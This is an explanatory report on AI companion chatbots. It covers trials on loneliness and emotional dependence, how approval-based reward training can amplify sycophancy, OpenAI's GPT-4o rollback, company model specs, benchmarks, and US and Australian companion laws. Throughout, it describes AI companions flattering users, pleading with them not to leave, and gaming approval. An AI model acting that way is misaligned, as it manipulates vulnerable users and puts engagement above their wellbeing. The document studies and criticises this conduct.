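In the best-known trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which differed in whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and in whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Most participants had never used a companion app.

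People remember the finding that the heaviest users ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers allowed for each person's starting point, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heaviest users could include the man whose friend moved abroad. The finding is a good reason to watch heavy users closely, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

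The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialized a little less with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial could test the effects of voice and topic. For a given amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. This result is less certain than it looks, because the engaging voice led people to talk for about six minutes a day, compared with just over four for text, so voice and text users who spent the same time may have been different kinds of people. The advantage also faded among those who talked longest. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on the chatbot, than people who chose their own topics.

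So a more human-sounding companion isn't necessarily more harmful. But software classified the engaging voice as ignoring the user's boundaries in 14% of messages, compared with 3% for text. Some of this may just be the voice system interrupting people before they had finished a thought.

Participants in the trial averaged five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Character.AI's users reportedly spend more than an hour and a half a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about heavy users, the group that worries legislators most.

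### What happens when researchers turn up the warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford varied the companion's behaviour more precisely. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship. By adding or subtracting that pattern while the model ran, they could adjust its warmth by degrees. At the warm end the model joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and took an interest in the user, while at the cold end it was formal and distant.

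Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks, with a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Participants also felt less understood by the AI over the month. Yet they became sadder about ending their conversations, and those with warm models became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, because people can want more of something without liking it more, as happens in addiction.

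About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters with it. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency, which goes a bit far. It is based on how a few ratings changed over four weeks, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the AI. They may simply have been sad that something pleasant was ending.

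After a month, users of warm and cold models showed no detectable difference in depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. Warm models lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, too small for most of them to notice, but one would hope for the opposite from a month of emotional support.

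The trial compared warm companions with colder AI, so this result doesn't show that warm companions are useless. The researchers also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. In that weaker comparison, a month of personal conversations left people about as well off as a single conversation did, while a month of political ones left them somewhat better off. The researchers suggest that personal conversations with AI may take up time people could spend on something more helpful.

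Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. By the study's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already slightly warm, not far below the level that produced the most attachment. Memory mostly made no difference.

### Flattery, and two weeks without AI

Warmth and flattery are different, though they often go together. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave every chatbot the same tone and varied only how it responded to the user's opinions. In their longest experiment, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal problems every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

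After three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. This seems to be because they now felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends and family, who became less impressive by comparison. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot made people expect that a friend would take more effort to understand them.

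The effect on satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned it as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated. But counting hours would miss this kind of harm, because a user can see her sister as often as before and enjoy it less.

Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for one day, and used a browser extension to block more than thirty services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again. Some of them had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

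This evidence is causal, but it comes mostly from people who use AI for work. Only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants also knew what they were giving up, and more of the one-day group dropped out. Their general well-being and mood did not change. Still, the result suggests that chatbots don't have to be romantic to crowd out people. Those who had been using ChatGPT the longest benefited most from the break, but daily hours of use made no difference.

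### A year on Character.AI and a quarter of a million Reddit posts

Trials rarely last more than a month, and ethics committees would not let researchers make people depend on a companion for years. The evidence on longer use and more devoted users is only correlational.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so, and came to use them more for companionship. Those who were still heavily involved at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. How much people used the app at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

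Zhang and colleagues think the chatbots displaced human company. That fits what people did when Zhao and colleagues took ChatGPT away, but Zhang's study can't confirm it. The researchers measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they couldn't tell which changed first. Almost two thirds of the original participants didn't take part in the second survey, and we don't know how they were doing.

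*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes an analysis by Yuan and colleagues, which found that companion users' social media posts came to express more distress of several kinds. In interviews, users also described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations. Chen and Hiniker mention a randomized experiment by Jiang and colleagues on real-life romance, in which a relationship with an AI companion drew time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. Because it was randomized, this experiment would be stronger evidence than a survey that companions displace human relationships.

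Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, asked whether a companion's role makes a difference. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions and sorted these into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher. They also looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including failed attempts to quit and disruption to the user's life.

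Romantic companions were associated with strong attachment, as one would expect. But posts about coaches and guardians mentioned disruption to daily life and offline relationships most often (25% and 19%). This doesn't show that coaches are riskier than romantic companions, because people may look for a coach when their lives are already in disorder, and people who post on Reddit are not typical users. The researchers inferred signs of addiction from the posts and did not diagnose anyone. One of those signs, using the companion to change one's mood, also fits ordinary behavior such as calling a friend after a bad day. The study is more useful as a warning against regulating only romantic apps.

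### Who gains, who loses and which features matter

Whether a companion helps depends largely on what the user would otherwise have done. She will probably feel better after talking to it than after watching videos alone, but the limited evidence suggests that she will feel worse than if she had texted another person. The people with most to gain are therefore those who have nobody to text that evening, and the benefit is most likely to last if the companion helps them find someone. Guingrich and Graziano found tentative support for this, since their chatbot users reported a growing desire to connect with other people during the first two weeks.

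The same isolated people may also be most at risk, because they have fewer friends to notice if something goes wrong. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had used companion apps before became more dependent on ChatGPT, as did those who trusted it more. These are only associations, but they can help researchers choose whom to study next. The large trials recruited ordinary adults, so they provide almost no evidence about children or people in a mental health crisis. An average effect close to zero is also compatible with serious harm to a few people, possibly including those whose deaths led to the lawsuits.

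A few weeks of moderate use seems to do most adults neither much good nor much harm. That is a weak defence of the products, because a companion that pleads with a user not to leave is acting against her wishes even if her loneliness score doesn't change.

The case against particular features is clearer than the case against companions in general. Experiments provide evidence against tactics that keep users talking when they try to say goodbye, a moderately relationship-seeking manner, and constant agreement. The evidence against jealousy, invented needs and endless follow-up questions comes from interviews, though there is little need for an experiment to show that a companion shouldn't threaten suicide. There is no good case yet against memory or an expressive voice.

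Users won't reliably reject the harmful features. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would like to keep using, 55% chose the agreeable one, often because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. The people who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A company that lets its customers vote on the next version will tend to end up with the agreeable chatbot.

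## How do developers try to train good conduct, and does it hold?

Much of the training that teaches a chatbot to behave well comes close to letting customers vote on how the next version behaves. A model that has only learned to predict text can converse, but it may be rude, useless or dangerous. Developers correct this with further training that rewards, among other things, replies that people like.

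### How a model learns from approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Its developers take a model that can predict text and train it on ideal replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the training software scores them, and the software adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. They repeat this over a very large number of prompts.

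Developers call the score the reward. It combines several signals, and in its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

reward = *a* × correctness + *b* × safety + *c* × user approval

The developers choose the signals and the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Only the total affects the model, so a reply gets the same credit whether people like it for a good reason or a bad one.

Suppose Nora's message about cutting off her sister gets two possible replies, a flattering one that praises her decision and a candid one that questions it. Of 100 users who compare them, 70 prefer the flattering one. In a standard version of the method, the developers fit a second model to such votes, and it learns to give the flattering reply a higher reward than the candid one. The difference is the logarithm of the odds, ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

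Before this training, the model wrote the flattering reply 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Developers don't let a model pursue reward without limit, because it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The training therefore maximizes

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where β is a number the developers choose, and a smaller β lets the model move further. The best possible model under this formula multiplies the old odds by e raised to the power of (reward gap ÷ β). If β is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 5.4, and the model now flatters 58% of the time. If β is 0.25, it flatters 88% of the time.

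Nobody told the model to flatter anyone, and 30 of the 100 users preferred candour. With the looser setting, the model still flatters nearly everyone, because this kind of training can exaggerate the majority's preference. The same procedure would teach candour if people rated the replies by how Nora's life went afterwards, but those ratings are much harder to collect than a thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

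On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

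The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small increase in the weight given to approval can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, and a flattering one scores 5 and 8. If approval counts half as much as quality, the candid reply wins by 10 to 9. If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by 13 to 12. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI presented its own explanation as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

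OpenAI's account of its testing is more worrying than the mistake itself. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance. OpenAI's managers chose the users' approval over the testers' unease. The training and the testing had both relied on whether people liked the replies, so the testing could hardly catch an error in the training.

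OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch, even when its metrics were good. It also admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The rollback left GPT-4o in place, and many people stayed attached to it. OpenAI restored it for paying users that August, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By the company's count, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day by then, though that would be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them campaigned to keep it under the slogan "keep4o" and wrote about losing a friend or partner.

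At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI reported that it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. By those measures, users who asked for GPT-4o back were asking for the less safe model. But they may have missed something other than its flattery. They had months of shared history with GPT-4o, and users of Replika grieved over an update that had nothing to do with flattery. Still, the episode shows that correcting a model late is hard on people who have already built part of their lives around its faults.

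### What the written codes ask for

Companies also write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models on them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. In October 2025, OpenAI added that a model should support and respect users' relationships with other people. In a March 2026 explanation of the document, it said its policy is to optimize replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

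OpenAI's latest Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

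*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually want as a decision she has already made. This is close to what the good friend did for Nora. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks well of the Spec overall but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed a section on loving humanity and described the removal as a change of style.

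Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an attempt to describe a good character. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they do us good and not out of compulsion. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give that support while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. The constitution's standard of honesty is stricter than most people's, since it rules out even white lies. Claude must also not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks.

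Anthropic makes an exception to its honesty rules for statements that both sides understand as a performance. If Claude told a user "I missed you" while speaking as itself, that would be a white lie. It might not be one if Claude were playing a character at the user's request, but many users of companions would find it hard to say whether they are talking to Claude or to the character.

The public statements of dedicated companion apps are less detailed. Replika's website promises a companion "who cares". Its terms of service describe software designed to improve users' mood and emotional well-being, and state that this is not medical or mental health care. The company thus encourages users to trust the companion while limiting its own responsibility. An outsider can compare a ChatGPT reply with the Model Spec and conclude that it broke a rule, but it is hard to tell whether a Replika reply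 breaks a promise to care.

However, the codes have two large gaps. First, OpenAI doesn't claim its models obey its Model Spec. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that the company still says the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as it warned a year earlier.

The second gap matters more for companions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority: fixed rules on the most serious matters, then OpenAI's own instructions, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Much of the document consists of defaults that developers or users can override. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out in an open market. That is a reasonable answer to an app that refuses too much, but much less reassuring about a companion app that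 pleads with people to stay, since the experiments on goodbyes suggest that the market punishes only some of those tactics. OpenAI does have a high-level commitment against using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version keeps both this and the ranking of instructions.

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults.

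### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the most detailed figures any company had published on how often people show signs of distress or attachment, and how well ChatGPT responds. For each of the paper's three subjects, the table gives the share of weekly users and of messages that showed possible signs of it. It also gives the share of replies from the August and October versions of GPT-5 that met OpenAI's standards in a difficult automated test. The last column shows how many fewer undesired answers clinicians found in the October version than in GPT-4o.

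| Subject | Weekly users | Messages | Automated test, August to October | Clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% to 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% to 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% to 97% | 42% fewer |

The often-repeated figure of 0.15% is a share of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and the share of messages is much smaller. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.2 million people who may be growing more attached to ChatGPT, and a similar number whose messages contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Altman's much lower figure of 1,500 a week was a rough estimate of how many people talk to ChatGPT and then die by suicide.

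These are estimates from software that searches for rare events. OpenAI compares this task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A different definition of attachment could also change the total a great deal. OpenAI counts signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, so the total shouldn't include people who are merely fond of ChatGPT.

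The rise from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance shows that a company can change this kind of conduct within weeks if it decides to. An addendum to GPT-5's system card, a technical report on the model's safety, gives nearly identical figures of 0.507 and 0.976. The earlier score also shows the limits of the claims made at GPT-5's launch, because a model can be better than GPT-4o at avoiding emotional reliance and still fail half of the hard cases.

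But OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, then used them both to train the model and to measure its progress. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model has learned OpenAI's idea of a good reply. Clinicians who rated replies to these messages agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so there may be no single right reply to many of them. The clinicians still found the new model clearly better than GPT-4o, which is stronger evidence than the score, but they did not compare it with the August version.

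OpenAI published an example of how it wanted ChatGPT to reply to a user who says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks him, explains that it is there to add to the good things people give him, not replace them, and tells him he deserves connection with others. This is much better than "I'll always be here for you". But ChatGPT also says it is "really glad" he enjoys their talks, and ends by asking what makes them feel easier than talking to people. The question might help him understand himself, but it also gives him a reason to continue the conversation.

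OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard tests for future models, alongside suicide and self-harm. People could then notice if a later model gets worse, provided the company keeps the test the same. But it has warned that its methods will change and that future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### The INTIMA benchmark

Outside researchers can test models without relying on the company's definitions. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses psychological theories and data from users to identify 31 behaviours that arise in AI companionship, and provides 368 prompts to elicit them. It classifies each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. All three researchers work at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models.

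In tests of Google's Gemma-3, Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude-4, all four models reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though they differed markedly. They also differed in which sensitive subjects they handled with more care. These were general-purpose models, so the tendency to act as a companion doesn't come only from companion apps.

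The result doesn't show that the models behaved badly, because some replies that reinforce companionship are just kind. Kaffee and colleagues think users need both emotional support and appropriate boundaries. A model could get a perfect score for boundaries by being cold to everyone. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models, or two versions of the same one, than for deciding how much warmth is too much. All four models are also old now.

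*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same measures during a conversation, each time a simulated user discloses something personal. Three judges, rather than the one used in INTIMA, rate every reply on ten behaviours, including sycophancy, attempts to isolate the user and attempts to keep her talking. The three all gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, which suggests that the categories are reasonably clear. These repeated ratings let researchers see whether a model becomes clingier as the user opens up, but the judges still see only one message and one reply at a time.

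### Why a good reply today may not last

A companion may give its user thousands of replies, so even a low failure rate adds up. If a model handled 97% of difficult conversations well, a user who had one every day for a month would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one bad reply, assuming the failures were independent. OpenAI chose its test cases to be unusually hard, so the real risk should be lower for most people, though perhaps not for someone in a crisis.

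Failures in long conversations are probably not independent either. A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, and after three hundred affectionate messages the most natural continuation is another affectionate message, since the text it learned from contains very few examples of a lover suddenly recommending a counsellor. A conversation can also become too long for the model to process in full. ChatGPT then drops part of it, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant messages. The dropped part could include a remark about suicide from early in the evening, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know what is gone.

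OpenAI has worked on this since Adam Raine's death. It built a set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm that were likely to make a model fail, and estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. It has also introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. So far, OpenAI applies this work to self-harm and harm to others, but not to emotional reliance, which also develops over time.

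A persona prompt can undo good training without anyone changing the model. Training teaches general habits, but the prompt adds a specific character who may have different ones. Gausen and colleagues, for example, found that models became less honest when given personas. Testing a model without a persona can't reveal this, so a score published by OpenAI or Anthropic shows little about how the model will behave when someone else prompts it to play a jealous boyfriend.

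The third weakness is that the provider can update a companion at any time. Every update to GPT-4o involved new training that combined many small adjustments, and OpenAI made five major updates in the model's first year. Any update could improve one kind of conduct and worsen another. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 did better on nearly everything but scored very slightly worse on extremism. A test result therefore applies only to the version of the model and the instructions that were tested.

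Single-reply tests have a deeper limitation, which would remain even if the model never changed. Suppose Nora has a bad day at work, and her companion listens and comforts her. Any judge would approve of the reply. But if this happens every evening for six months, and she stops telling her sister anything because she has already told the companion, something has gone wrong that no single reply shows. Encouraging a user to seek help elsewhere can also go badly. In an exchange from *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a chatbot encouraged a user to see a therapist, which most tests would count as exemplary, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. The researchers tried to detect trouble in the user's messages instead of the chatbot's replies.

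### Telling reliance from overreliance

The researchers studied real conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. After removing purely fictional role play, they had 114 conversations from 110 adults. They used earlier studies to list 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified, or declaring that nobody else can meet one's needs. They listed separately 35 harms that can result from the relationship. Keeping the lists separate lets them ask whether dependence actually hurts people, which they would have to assume if they used a single score for "unhealthy use".

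Three to five people read each transcript and kept the labels that a majority supported. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only 10% of the users' messages. Harm that the readers could link to the AI appeared in 12 conversations, or about 10.5%. Five conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed possible overreliance.

The 63% is less alarming than it looks, partly because the most widespread behaviour, treating the AI as a real companion, includes asking a character to share stories of his life as a spy. The researchers stress that none of these behaviours proves a problem by itself. The donors were volunteers, and many of the records were short, so the figures can't show how common overreliance is among users in general.

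Next, the researchers tested whether AI models could find the same behaviours. They used three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run on their own computers without sending intimate conversations to a company. They scored each detector from 0 to 1, combining the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of real cases it found. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one detector reached 0.70 and also performed well overall. The best detector for people letting the AI judge their feelings scored 0.93.

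No setup ever detected users saying that they didn't need to talk to other people, or returning to the app compulsively. The first occurred only five times in the data and the second once, so this was a weak test of the detectors. But both behaviours are central to overreliance. Compulsion shows mostly in when and how often somebody opens the app, so the provider's usage logs would reveal it far better than the text of conversations does.

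Some of the successes also rest on weak evidence. A perfect score for detecting users who felt less alone is based on seven messages in four conversations. The researchers also tested many setups and chose the best one using the same data they reported scores on, which tends to make results look better than they would be with new users.

The biggest problem is that the researchers tested the detectors on sets in which one message in five was a real case. In the full conversations, users let the AI judge their feelings in only 87 of 12,726 messages, or about one in 146. If a detector finds 93% of the real cases in the test set and 93% of its alarms are correct, it wrongly flags 7 of every 400 other messages. At those rates, it would find 81 of the 87 real cases in the full conversations and raise about 220 false alarms, so nearly three in four alarms would be wrong. It might do better in practice,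 because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately confusing. Nobody has measured this, and the researchers warn against reading their scores as accuracy in real use.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the provider responds. The user loses only a few seconds if the companion just asks what she thinks before offering its own opinion, but locking her account or contacting someone else could take away a comfort that was doing her no harm. The researchers therefore want stronger evidence for more intrusive measures, and would not let software alone trigger a drastic one. They also recommend acting on recurring patterns, which should remove many false alarms.

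Detecting dependence over months requires somebody to keep and analyse people's most private conversations. A provider that can identify its most dependent users to protect them can also use that information to sell them subscriptions.

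## What do existing laws and standards require?

Providers still largely decide for themselves whether to protect their most dependent users or sell to them. Engineers and research funders wrote the first rules for robots, years before any legislature took an interest in chatbots.

### Principles and standards for robots

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, gathered experts who wrote five principles of robotics. The principles are meant for the people who design, build and use robots, rather than for robots themselves, as Asimov's laws were. Under the principles, nobody should design a robot mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. Humans are the responsible agents and should make robots comply with existing law, including privacy law. Robots are products and should be safe and secure. Designers should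 not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. Finally, it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The fourth principle applies directly to companions. In their commentary, the experts accepted that robot toys could comfort people who can't keep a pet. But they worried that once an owner was attached, the manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs and charge for meeting them. The case of the AI boyfriend who blocked his user after quarrels, so that she used up her free messages winning him back, is close to what they feared. They did not object to a robot that seems to have feelings, provided that people can find out what it really is. The principle therefore does little for a user who knows what her companion is and is attached to it anyway.

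ISO 13482, published in 2014 by the International Organization for Standardization, covers personal care robots: mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, design them out where possible, add protective measures against those that remain, and warn users about any risks still left. Most of the hazards it covers are physical, such as collisions, falls and overheating batteries. A household robot could meet the standard and still manipulate its owner emotionally, for example by pleading with them not to go out.

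IEEE 7014, published in 2024 by a large professional body for engineers, is the standard closest to this subject. It sets out ethical considerations and practices for people who develop and use technology with "emulated empathy", meaning technology that detects, responds to or simulates human emotions. IEEE has also begun work on a recommended practice for general-purpose AI that acts as a partner to its user. According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, China's industry ministry issued a system of standards for humanoid robots in 2026 that addresses physical safety and responsibility when AI has a physical body.

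None of these documents binds a company by itself. They gain legal force when a law refers to them, a hospital writes them into a purchasing contract, or a court uses them to decide what a careful manufacturer would have done. The newer statutes on AI companions are binding, and they mostly apply to software whether or not it has a body. A robot that talks about its owner's day could fall under several of them. PARO, the robot seal that doesn't talk, falls outside California's law, which covers only systems that people can address in ordinary language.

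### Locks and blocks, relationships and accountability

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) divides the new rules into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" limit who can use a companion and what it can produce, for instance through an age check or a filter against sexual content. Relational measures, such as reminders that the companion isn't human and OpenAI's practice of moving a severely distressed user to a less emotive model, deal with unhealthy patterns between the user and the companion. Accountability measures, such as complaint systems, compliance reports and the right to sue, make the provider answer to someone outside the company.

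Each kind can fail where the others work. An age check doesn't protect adults, and a filter that examines single replies will miss dependence that develops slowly. A relational measure could catch that dependence, but a provider that adopts the measure voluntarily can also drop it. An annual report makes it harder to drop a measure quietly, but is of little use if the law never required the right measures. Fraser and colleagues find that no existing regime has all three kinds in full.

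### New York and California

New York's Article 47 took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify, so a provider could argue that the law doesn't cover its companion because the companion never asks unprompted emotional questions.

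An operator has two duties. It must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and refer that user to a crisis service. It must also tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues.

California followed in October 2025. Its legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot more broadly, as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. As signed, it requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services and publish details of the protocol.

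SB 243 requires more of operators when they know a user is a minor. They have to tell the minor that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, SB 243 was the first of these laws with protections tailored to minors. But the knowledge requirement limits these protections a good deal, because SB 243 doesn't require an age check. An operator that avoids learning its users' ages therefore has fewer duties than one that asks.

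The two states' laws also differ on whether they cover ChatGPT, as Fraser and colleagues point out. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California exempts a bot only if people use it solely for customer service, productivity and similar purposes. People clearly use ChatGPT for other things too, so California's law seems to cover it, but OpenAI could argue that New York's does not. Fraser and colleagues want the laws to cover unclear cases, and they are right, because many people who use AI for emotional support use general-purpose chatbots.

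The two laws are also enforced differently. In New York, the attorney general can ask a court to stop the violation and impose a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day, which goes to a suicide prevention fund. Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue under both laws, but New York's enacted text mentions only the attorney general. In California, an injured user can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

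Which of these threatens a provider more depends on the size of its service. New York's maximum is about $5.5 million for a full year, regardless of how many people the provider has failed. If 100,000 Californians could each prove one violation and an injury, they would be entitled to at least $100 million in total. The injury would be the hardest part to prove, and Fraser and colleagues note that the cost and stress of litigation keep many people from trying.

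From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they follow. The office will publish the data. A rising number of referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that the software has become better at detecting distress, or that it is flagging more harmless messages by mistake. The reports won't measure how many users have become dependent. In 2026, California lawmakers took up another bill on companion chatbots, SB 1119.

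### Australia's code for online services

In Australia, industry bodies drafted the Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, approved and enforces it. Companies that break it can face penalties of up to A$49.9 million, according to Fraser and colleagues.

The code covers services that can generate or give access to harmful material, including chatbots, pornography sites and file-hosting services such as Dropbox. A provider of generative AI must assess the risk that its system will produce sexually explicit material, material about self-harm or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must introduce age assurance and control access. If the risk is medium, the provider can choose between age assurance and safeguards that make harmful output less likely.

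The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Their terms must require customers to obey Australian law and the code, and they must enforce those terms. They also need a way to take complaints, and they report to the regulator on their compliance. These rules could partly address the problem that no provider controls a companion once a user has downloaded it to their own computer, because they apply to the platforms that distribute the models. How well this works will depend on whether a distributor can tell what a customer has built with one of the many models it hosts.

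Fraser and colleagues consider the Australian model the most balanced of those they compare, because industry contributes its expertise and a regulator can still punish failure. Ciriello discloses an honorary advisory role with that regulator, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Providers must appoint trust and safety staff, answer the regulator's questions and submit annual compliance reports, which makes them far more accountable than either American state does. The code says very little about relationships, so the regulator could do almost nothing about a companion that begs its user to stay every night but never produces sexual or violent material or anything about self-harm. The code allows for future guidance on risk assessment, which the commissioner could use to address dependence.

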